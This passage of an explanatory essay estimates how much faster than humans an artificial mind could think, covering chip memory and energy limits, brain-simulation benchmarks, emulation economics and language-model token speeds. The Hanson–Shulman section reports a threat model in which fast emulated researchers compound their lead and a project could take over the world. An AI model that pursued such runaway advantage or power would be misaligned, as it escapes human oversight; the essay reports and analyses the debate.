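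Such a network would run at a fifth of human speed on an H100, even though the chip's components are millions of times faster than neurons. Adding more GPUs doesn't help if the network grows to fill them too, because each one adds another 80 gigabytes to read along with its extra reading speed. A thousand full H100s take 24 milliseconds to read their memory, the same as one. An operator could cut this to 2.4 milliseconds by spreading the network across ten times as many chips and using only a tenth of each one's memory.

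A brain-sized network needs about 125 terabytes of memory, by Cannell's count of about 200 trillion synapses storing roughly 5 bits each. That would fill about 1,560 H100s, or about 11,400 of the wafers in the last row, whose fast on-chip memory holds much less than ordinary memory of the same size and cost. Cannell notes that a thousand or so GPUs could fetch a weight once and apply it to a thousand different copies of the network before fetching the next one. Reading memory therefore limits the speed of one mind much more than the number of minds a machine can run.

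The table leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results when a network spans several of them. None can continue until the exchange is finished. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among 16 or more. Three of the slower exchanges add 4.5 microseconds to a neural step. That hardly matters on H100s, but it would cut N on the wafers from 1,000 to about 530. The assumption covers groups of up to 128 chips, and exchanges among 11,400 wafers would probably be slower.

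Software also adds delay. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion parameters producing a single stream of text. The H100 achieved only 27 per cent of its peak reading speed, while NVIDIA's much slower L4 achieved 81 per cent of its own. The study traces the H100's shortfall to the time an ordinary processor takes to launch each small task on the GPU. Better software can remove much of this overhead, so the shortfall reflects present practice more than the limits of the chips. Still, faster memory alone may produce less speed than the formula predicts.

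### Most neurons are silent

A synapse is active only when the neuron before it fires, so a machine could skip the weights of silent neurons. At Cannell's average of one signal every two seconds, only one synapse in 400 is active during any 5-millisecond step. An H100 that read only the active weights would finish each step in 60 microseconds instead of 24 milliseconds, and N would rise from 0.2 to about 80. If neurons averaged 20 spikes a second, as McCulloch thought, one synapse in ten would be active and N would be only about 2.

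GPUs are bad at taking advantage of this because they read memory most efficiently in long, regular runs, and the neurons that fire are scattered unpredictably. Patel and Singh likewise report that skipping an artificial network's weights in a regular pattern speeds up existing chips predictably, although skipping them irregularly could save more if general-purpose hardware didn't mostly fail to achieve those savings. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout and put memory beside each processing unit, handle scattered firing much better.

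Many language models use a coarser kind of sparsity called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's sections. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but reads only 12.9 billion of them per step, about 3.6 times fewer. All the weights still have to stay in memory, because the next step may need any of them. The same would be true of a simulated brain, so sparse firing would reduce the amount of reading but it would still need all 1,560 GPUs.

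It helps the wafers less. The 4.9 microseconds would shrink to one four-hundredth, about 0.012 microseconds, but the 4.5 microseconds of waiting for other chips would remain, so N would rise only from about 530 to 1,100.

### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cannell argues that running slowly is a good use of so little power. He starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. Sending a signal reliably takes considerably more energy than this minimum, and the energy needed grows with the length of the wire. From the brain's wiring and synapses, Cannell calculates that it already operates within a factor of about ten of the energy that reliable signalling requires.

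If Cannell is right, a brain's power use must rise in proportion to its speed. He takes the brain's computing to use 10 watts at 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. A brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be far hotter than the surface of the Sun. Within a fixed power budget, a designer can choose a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for anything that has to learn, because it must store what it learns over a lifetime. He doesn't think the low voltage of neurons explains their slowness, since a digital circuit at the same voltage could still switch a thousand times faster.

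Cannell concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain if the brain had "equivalent hardware" and the same clock speed. Readers of his later post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) replied that the conclusion depends on the word "equivalent". They argued that an artificial brain on gigahertz hardware would already be much faster than a biological one, so the claim does not usefully limit how much faster than people machines could be. They also asked why efficiency should matter so much to a builder who can use a factory and a power station, since a jet is faster than a bird and carries passengers, even if the bird can fly further on the same energy. By one reader's account, Cannell had granted that energy would not tightly constrain the first human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost.

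The energy needed to think that fast is also disputed. Cannell's post quotes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, an ideal machine using 40 watts could think a million times faster than a person. By Cannell's estimate, speeding up a 20-watt brain a millionfold would take 20 megawatts, a normal load for a data centre.

Even Cannell's figure allows a very fast mind if the hardware can be larger than a skull. A processor can give off roughly 100 watts per square centimetre before cooling becomes difficult. At that density, 20 megawatts needs 20 square metres of chip, or a square about 4.5 metres wide. A signal at half the speed of light takes 30 billionths of a second to cross it, which would limit N to about 170,000 if each neural step required one crossing. A lower speedup needs less power and therefore a smaller machine,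 which signals cross sooner, and the two limits meet at an N of about 300,000. This assumes hardware as efficient as the brain, which nobody has built.

Defenders of the 10,000-fold estimate also cite power density as evidence. A processor 1 millimetre thick gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, so silicon can operate at a power density 100,000 times higher. Chip designers generally turn extra power into speed, so these defenders argue that the brain's computation could run much faster on silicon.

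The ratio of power densities equals the speedup only if both machines use the same energy for each neural step. By Erdil's comparison they don't, because an H100 draws 700 watts to do about as much arithmetic as the brain does on 20 watts, or 35 times the power. Dividing 100,000 by 35 gives a speedup of a little under 3,000. The calculation also leaves out the volume of the cooling equipment and separate memory that the processor needs to run. So power density gives a figure in the same broad range as Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, but it is weak evidence for either figure.

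### How much computing a brain does

Erdil's figure for the brain, 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, is common. The most thorough attempt to find the right number is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's known mechanisms. Another takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle to set an upper limit.

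He gave the most weight to the first method and found a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough to match human performance, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10 per cent. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create, rather than of how much the brain itself performs.

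The range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about what to assume where evidence is lacking. Some start from simple models of neurons that have worked reasonably well and add complexity only when they have to. Others start from the full biological detail and want proof before leaving any of it out. Carlsmith reports that nobody has yet built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaves like the real animal in a wide range of situations, though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists mapped their connections in 1986.

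This uncertainty affects how much hardware and power a fast mind would need. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a human-level mind needs the same number, N = 1,000 takes 1,000 H100s' worth of arithmetic, drawing 700 kilowatts. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, it takes 100,000 H100s and 70 megawatts. If a human-level mind needed 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, running it even at human speed would take a million H100s. Carlsmith warns against treating such totals as a machine specification, because memory and the speed of moving data are separate requirements. A cluster may have enough arithmetic for N = 1,000 and still read its weights far too slowly to reach that speed.

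### The speedup that survives

Patel and Singh put the energy of one arithmetic operation on a chip at a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At three picojoules per operation, one pass over 200 trillion synapses uses 600 joules. A mind at human speed, taking 200 neural steps a second, would therefore need roughly 120 kilowatts, or 300 watts if the machine handles only the one synapse in 400 that is active. These two cases correspond to 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, both within Carlsmith's plausible range.

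| N | Time per neural step | Distance a signal can cover in that time | Power, every synapse | Power, active synapses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 milliseconds | 750 kilometres | 120 kilowatts | 300 watts |
| 1,000 | 5 microseconds | 750 metres | 120 megawatts | 300 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 0.5 microseconds | 75 metres | 1.2 gigawatts | 3 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 5 billionths of a second | 75 centimetres | 120 gigawatts | 300 megawatts |

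The power figures are minimums because they include the energy for arithmetic but not for moving data. By Patel and Singh's numbers, fetching every weight from separate memory chips would use roughly 50 times as much energy as the arithmetic, which is another reason a fast mind needs its memory on the chip.

A speedup of several hundred to about 1,000 looks achievable with kinds of memory that engineers already know how to make. The machine would be very expensive because it would need more than ten thousand wafers, but a large data centre could supply the power. At a speedup of 10,000, the machine would have half a microsecond to read the active weights and exchange results between wafers, and a single round of exchange among a large group of chips takes three times that long today. No law of physics rules out this speedup, and faster connections might make it achievable. At a speedup of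 a million, every part involved in a step would have to lie within 75 centimetres of the others, and that space would have to hold 125 terabytes of on-chip memory and shed hundreds of megawatts of heat. If the machine computed every synapse, it would draw more than twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025, which used 485 terawatt-hours that year according to Patel and Singh.

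So premise 2 holds, but with a much smaller multiple than the comparison of components suggests, and only for someone who has the right software. These limits also assume a network the size of a brain. If human ability needs only a hundredth as many weights, it needs a hundredth of the memory, so the chips can sit closer together and higher speeds become practical. If the software needs several times as many sequential steps as a brain, N falls by the same factor.

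Hardware is a stronger reason than electricity to run a mind slowly. A machine at N = 1,000 draws 1,000 times the power of one at N = 1 but finishes a year of thinking in 8.8 hours, so that year takes the same energy at either speed, about 2,600 kilowatt-hours if the machine handles only active synapses. But Davies and colleagues found that ordinary memory gives more total output per dollar and per watt than the on-chip designs that produce the fastest single stream. The engineer who described dedicated chips to Erdil expected owners to earn more by sharing slower hardware among many users. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore run many minds at moderate speed or a few very fast ones, and would probably choose the few only for work that cannot be divided.

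## How fast brain simulations run

The speed limits in the last section come from calculation. Neuroscientists have also timed simulated nerve tissue against living tissue, which is the most direct test of premise 2. Their usual measure is the real-time factor, the computing time a simulation needs for each second of brain activity. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define it as

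*q* = *T*<sub>wall</sub> / *T*<sub>model</sub>

where *T*<sub>wall</sub> is the time on the laboratory clock and *T*<sub>model</sub> is the stretch of brain activity that the simulation covers. A factor of 10 means ten times slower than biology, and a factor of 0.1 means ten times faster. If the simulated tissue were a whole mind that thought as well as the original, N would be 1/*q*.

### Small circuits that outrun biology

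Engineers have timed simulations of the cortical microcircuit, the network beneath one square millimetre of the brain's outer surface, more carefully than those of any other tissue. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of it in 2014, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. The model uses point neurons, which have no shape. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes.

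Engineers adopted the model as a benchmark and competed to run it faster. In 2018 the best real-time factor (computing time divided by simulated time) was 1.8, on a single GPU. A year later SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small, low-power processors, ran the model in exactly real time. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran it faster than real time on an ordinary server and reached their best factor, 0.53, on two servers. In 2023 neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 boards with reprogrammable chips, reached 0.05, which is 20 times faster than biology.

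So electronics can run faster than a piece of cortex with a realistic density of connections. The benchmark doesn't show whether the simulated tissue could do the work of real cortex, because it checks only statistics such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated. Senk and colleagues note that giving all the connections of one type the same average strength leaves the measured correlations unchanged. If a brain stores memories in the differences between those strengths, as most neuroscientists think, a network could lose all its memories and still pass the benchmark.

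### Circuits built to run fast

Those machines calculate what each neuron does. The BrainScaleS chips, developed at Heidelberg University, imitate neurons physically instead. Each neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage follows much the same equation as a cell membrane's. The time a circuit takes to charge is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) divided by the current. The designers used small capacitors and large currents, so the circuits go through the same changes thousands of times faster than a biological neuron. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), they chose large currents for precision, and the circuits cannot run slowly enough to interact with the world in real time.

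*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes a BrainScaleS chip with 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses that runs 1,000 times faster than biology. The older system in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) fills a whole silicon wafer and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. It has 196,000 neuron circuits but only 43 million synapses, too few for the microcircuit, so researchers ran a scaled-down version.

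These circuits don't slow down as the network grows, as long as spikes still arrive on time. But every synapse needs its own piece of silicon, and a brain with 200 trillion synapses would fill about 4.7 million wafers. At a speedup of 10,000, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two brain regions would have to arrive within a microsecond, so the wafers carrying those regions could be at most about 150 metres apart. Senk and colleagues give an upper limit of 12 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for each signal a synapse passes on. If the average synapse passes on one signal every two seconds of brain time, as Cannell estimated, the whole machine would draw up to 12 gigawatts at that speedup.

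### Large brains that run slowly

In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments to track how voltage spreads through the cell's branches. Arkhipov told GeekWire that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate, and that it is not uncommon for simulations this detailed to run thousands of times slower than real time.

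The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes two human-scale simulations, both with point neurons. One covers the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The other, the Digital Twin Brain, covers the whole brain, and its speed depends on how often the neurons fire.

| Simulated tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
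|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down microcircuit, analogue | up to 196,000 | up to 43 million | One BrainScaleS wafer | 0.0001 |
| Small analogue network | 512 | 131,072 | One BrainScaleS-2 chip | 0.001 |
| Microcircuit, point neurons | about 100,000 | about 1 billion | neuroAIx, 35 boards | 0.05 |
| Microcircuit, point neurons | about 100,000 | about 1 billion | Two servers | 0.53 |
| Mouse cortex, hundreds of compartments per neuron | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 |
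| Human brain, point neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Human cerebellum, point neurons | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer | 578 |

This pattern arises partly because researchers who get a bigger computer usually simulate more brain rather than the same brain faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) mentions an earlier model the size of a rat's brain, with 58 million neurons, that took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The human-scale model has about 1,500 times as many neurons, and its best time is also 65 seconds. Simulating neurons in more detail also takes more computing power. The human-scale model has 1,800 times as many synapses as the mouse cortex simulation but runs only two to four times slower, largely because its neurons are much simpler.

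### Time steps, messages and memory

Even for a small neural network, adding hardware eventually stops making the simulation faster. Most simulators advance in steps of at most 0.1 milliseconds of brain time to keep spike timing accurate. To run N times faster than real time, the machine must finish each step in at most 100/N microseconds. At N = 100, each step can take only one microsecond, but sending a message between two servers takes about 5 microseconds on older networking hardware and 0.5 on modern hardware. A single GPU avoids this delay, but starting tasks on it also takes time. One popular simulator starts four GPU tasks at every step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start, so it cannot run much more than 10 times faster than real time.

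This affects the estimates in the last section, which assumed one exchange of results for every 5 milliseconds of brain time. An emulation that had to track spikes to the nearest tenth of a millisecond would take 50 times as many steps. If the wafers described in that section needed 4.5 microseconds of communication at every step, N could not exceed about 22. The higher figures of several hundred to 1,000 therefore depend on software that exchanges results less often.

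The brain's own delays make this easier. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, so the message reporting it can take time too. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this delay when simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was not due until 76 steps after the spike, so the processors could send it while they worked on later steps. Messages averaged only 357 bytes, but the links work best with several thousand, so the software bundled them. This way of sending messages made the simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than standard methods did. Feng and colleagues do not report how much brain time their runs covered, so CerebroSim has no published real-time factor. It sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, only about 1 per cent of its processors' peak, so arithmetic clearly did not limit its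 speed.

Memory is the other constraint. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 10<sup>15</sup>. Storing their strengths alone would take about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), eight times the 125 terabytes assumed earlier. CerebroSim can avoid storing most of its synapses by recreating a neuron's connections whenever it fires, using a random-number formula that gives the same result every time. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 per cent of its original level in a test on a small part of the model. The method works because the connections are random draws that never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store connections that matched that person's and update them as it learned.

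### How far the field is from an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The human-scale simulations mainly test what computers can handle. Their builders inferred the wiring from brain scans, because the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is about one cubic millimetre. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see single spikes. Arkhipov gave a similar warning about the simulated mouse cortex, which cannot rewire itself and leaves out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond.

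*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms. It suggests that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, far fewer synapses than the microcircuit that already runs at 20 times biological speed. If point neurons turn out to be detailed enough, the first emulated fly could think faster than a living one.

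### Buying speed

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson described an economy of human brain emulations, or "ems". He argued that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because an em that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much hardware working in parallel. A thousand ems at human speed therefore cost about as much as one em at a thousand times human speed, and they do the same total amount of thinking in a year. An employer would have reason to choose the single fast em when the work cannot be divided or a deadline is close. Hanson expected typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than people.

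Measurements fit this rule as long as every processor has plenty of work. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the nodes running their whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, it ran about 3.8 times faster. A model half the size ran only 5.7 times faster when given eight times as many nodes, because the processors could no longer fit all their messaging into the time they spent computing. The microcircuit stops speeding up in proportion to its hardware much sooner. In 2018, going from three servers to twelve made it less than twice as fast and raised the energy used per synaptic signal by about 70 per cent. The rule also fails at very low speeds, since an owner has to pay for an em's memory however slowly it thinks.

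Even at human speed, an em would be expensive to run on current hardware. neuroAIx uses 48 nanojoules per synaptic signal, about 16,000 times the 3 picojoules assumed for arithmetic in the last section. At that efficiency, an em with 200 trillion synapses, each passing on a signal every two seconds, would draw 4.8 megawatts. Running it for a year would take 42 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $4 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

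### Would the first emulations be slow or fast?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about what would happen once an emulation worked. Hanson expected a project to spend all it could afford on accuracy until it had an emulation that was sane and cooperative. The first one would probably be too expensive to compete with human workers. The team would then look for shortcuts in the software, checking after each one that the emulation stayed sane. He expected these shortcuts to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. Companies would start selling emulations when they became cheaper than human wages, adjusted for any difference in speed. He expected fierce competition and many leaks, so he doubted that any one project could get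 far enough ahead to take over the world.

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of researchers, who would know more about emulation than almost anyone else. The project could emulate its own engineers and have the copies work on the software. Once the copies ran faster than people, they would find further savings sooner, and those savings would let the project run more copies or run them faster. The copies could also look for new ways to raise money and obtain hardware.

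The easy savings that Hanson predicted help Shulman's case. By Hanson's rule, a thousandfold cut in cost would let the same budget run a thousand emulations at human speed instead of one, or a single emulation at 1,000 times human speed. A rival one year behind would then be up to a thousand years behind in engineering work. Hanson's case therefore depends on the savings leaking to competitors, or running out, before the leader builds up such an advantage. Neither Hanson nor Shulman had data on how quickly the savings would come, and there is still none because nobody has a working human emulation.

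More evidence is available about the first emulation's starting speed, which depends on whether computers or brain data come last. If computers come last, a project will probably switch its emulation on as soon as any machine can run it, and it will be slow. If brain data come last, as the 2025 assessment suggests, hardware will have had decades to improve, which is known as a hardware overhang. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed of reading memory has grown about 1.6-fold every two years and the speed of links between chips about 1.4-fold. Twenty more years at those rates would multiply them by about 110 and 29. The Digital Twin Brain now runs 65 times slower than real time. On the same number of chips, it would then run 2.2 times slower than real time if the links between chips limited it, or 1.7 times faster if memory did.

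That would put a first emulation made of point neurons near human speed, unless its owners bought many more chips or found Hanson's easy savings. An emulation that needed as much detail as the mouse cortex simulation would start much slower. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second for a human brain, depending on how much biological detail matters. On a fixed budget, an emulation that needs ten times as much computation runs about ten times slower.

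## How fast today's AI systems think

Nobody can time a human brain emulation yet, but anyone can time language models as they write programs, reports and proofs. Their speed is usually measured in tokens per second, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. Leading models write roughly 50 tokens a second at their standard speed, about 15 times as fast as people speak. Their speed advantage over people in finishing a piece of work varies far more from task to task than their writing speed does.

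### One token after another

A language model can read quickly because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the network can process thousands of tokens in parallel. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time. Each pass through the network gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so these passes can't run at the same time, however many chips the operator has. Models that reason before they answer write out their reasoning in the same way, often over thousands of tokens.

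The time a model takes to finish a job is therefore roughly

time = time to read the prompt + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + time spent waiting for tools

where tools are the programs, searches and websites that the model uses along the way.

How many tokens a model produces per second depends on how long each pass takes. For a single user, most of that time goes on reading the model's weights from memory and waiting for chips to exchange results. Davies and colleagues calculated that a pass would take half a millisecond for a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, which would give 2,000 tokens a second. Customers usually get far fewer because operators batch their requests, so that the chips read the weights once per pass and produce one token for each of many users.

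Suppose reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, and each user in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds because the chips must also read that user's stored text. A lone user gets 99 tokens a second. With 100 users, a pass takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second and the machine produces 5,000 in total. Serving 100 users instead of one therefore halves the speed for each user and cuts the cost of a token by a factor of about 50. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* call the two quantities interactivity (tokens per second per user) and throughput (tokens per second per chip), and every company that runs models has to choose a balance between them.

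### Ways to write faster

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses together, which it can do because it is now reading them instead of writing them. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If each guess has a probability *p* of passing and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

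(1 − *p*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *p*)

If a small model guesses four tokens ahead and each guess has an 80 per cent chance of passing the large model's check, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. The quality of the text doesn't suffer, because the large model still makes the final choice of every token. The gain is greatest when the next word is easy to guess, as in routine code.

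Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. This saves the most time when the model serves a single user. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different parts of the model, so the chips have to read most of the weights anyway.

Specialised chips shorten the time spent reading the model from memory. The chipmaker Cerebras keeps the whole model in memory on wafer-sized chips and reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate, which implies a standard rate of about 54.

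A few models use diffusion instead of writing one token at a time. They draft a whole block of text and improve all of it together over several passes, so arithmetic limits their speed more than memory does. Google reports in *DiffusionGemma* that its diffusion model of that name generates over 1,000 tokens a second on a single H100, though Google still recommends its ordinary Gemma 4 models where quality matters most. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) timed DiffusionGemma on a free public service and got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

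### Token speeds and human speeds

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, so a model generating 100 tokens a second writes about 30 times faster than a person talks. People read silently at around 240 words a minute (5.3 tokens a second) and ordinarily type at around 50 words a minute (1.1 tokens a second).

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of typing |
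|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 14 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 19 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 25 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 60 | 180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 675 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 295 | 880 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 | 1,080 |

The two GPT-6 Astra figures are medians from live traffic, which the cloud company Vercel publishes in *GPT-6 Astra* and a companion page on the fast mode. The second row comes from *Claude Fable 5.1* by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, and the fourth comes from *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. The last row is OpenAI's own figure, as Willison quotes it. The three fastest systems in the table are not the most capable models on sale. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times its standard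 speed. If that standard speed is close to its predecessor's, the fast mode would reach about 155 tokens a second.

Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second gives similar ratios. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. A token has nearly four characters, so GPT-6 Astra produces about 175 bits a second, or 18 times the human rate, and the fastest model in the table produces about 450 times that rate. This assumes that the models' text is as hard to predict as a person's. The comparison also covers only output, and a brain processes much more information than it expresses.

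### What speed costs

OpenAI sells the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at several speeds. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists these prices for a million tokens of output:

| Service | Price | Compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background requests, done within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background requests, done within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
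| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

Fast modes are less fast than their headline figures suggest. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol but guarantees only 80 tokens a second, about 1.5 times the standard rate. On Vercel's live traffic, GPT-6 Astra's fast mode was 1.8 times as fast as standard service and cost twice as much.

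The premium for faster output has fallen. When Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, as Willison noted in *Claude* (2026). Customers now pay twice the normal price for up to 2.5 times the speed, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

These prices break Hanson's rule for emulations, under which a given piece of thinking costs the same at any speed. A long answer from GPT-6.2 Astra will cost six times as much on Ultrafast as on the standard service, and 12 times as much as in a batch job. If Ultrafast makes this model 14 times faster, the most it speeds up GPT-5.6 Sol, an hour of Ultrafast will cost 84 times as much as an hour of the standard service. Under Hanson's rule, it would cost 14 times as much. Smaller batches explain part of the difference, since fewer users share each reading of the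 weights. The rest may be a premium that customers in a hurry will pay. OpenAI's own engineers, for example, use Ultrafast to find the cause when a system has broken down.

### Why token counts mislead

A model can take six times as long to finish its work while writing at the same speed. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for each setting on the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that includes programming, office work and science.

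| Effort | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3.1 | 3 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6.6 | 6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 8.0 | 37 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 9.4 | 97 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 19.2 | 200 | 57 |

The model generated 10.3 million tokens over the whole index at low effort and 54.3 million at maximum effort, and generating the extra tokens accounted for nearly all of the extra time. Longer reasoning brought smaller and smaller gains, but the slowest setting still scored highest.

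The pattern holds across models. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest score and took 41.5 minutes per task. Its *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna at low effort as the quickest model, at 0.6 minutes, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at low effort as the third quickest. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens a model writes by its speed. This leaves out any wait for tools, so a real job can take longer.

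A model that generates tokens quickly can also lose time before it starts its answer. Cerebras compared Kimi K2.6 running on its chips with Gemini 3.5 Flash, using a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. Kimi generated 5.4 times as many tokens per second, but its whole response, including processing the prompt and reasoning, was only 3.1 times as fast, taking 5.6 seconds compared with 17.5 for Gemini.

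Another problem with comparing tokens to human words is that people do much of their thinking without words. You can recognize a friend or catch a ball without forming a sentence, and some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. A model also does some of its work within each pass, without writing anything, but it has to carry a long argument forward mostly through what it writes. It may need a page of text to check something that a carpenter sees at a glance. In other cases it needs fewer words than a person would, such as when it recalls a formula that the person would have to derive. So a model that writes 15 times faster than people speak might think much more or much less than 15 times faster than they do. The only way to find out is to time both on the same tasks.

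### Timing models and people on the same work

Models have their clearest lead in reading. The prompt in the Cerebras comparison is about 7,500 words long, which would take a person 31 minutes to read. Typing an answer of 375 words would take another seven or eight minutes. Kimi did both about 400 times faster than a person would, and Gemini about 130 times faster. These ratios compare only time, since the test didn't measure whether the answers were as good as a careful reader's.

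Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of human and AI work on *GDPval*, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and completed them, typically producing documents, slides or spreadsheets. Other professionals then compared each human version with a model's without knowing which was which. The human work took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took around four and a half minutes, making it about 90 times faster. The graders judged its work to be at least as good as the professional's in about 39 per cent of cases.

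An N of 90 therefore applied only to the successful minority, and nobody knew in advance which results those would be. Somebody had to check, and a professional needed 109 minutes on average to review a result. Let *H* be the time the job takes a person, *M* the model's time, *R* the time for review and *w* the chance that the result is good enough. If a professional tries the model once and does the job by hand whenever the result falls short, the average time is

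*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

which comes to about 361 minutes, so the professional works only 1.1 times faster than without the model. Running the model again until it succeeds takes (*M* + *R*) / *w* on average, or about 292 minutes, a speedup of 1.4.

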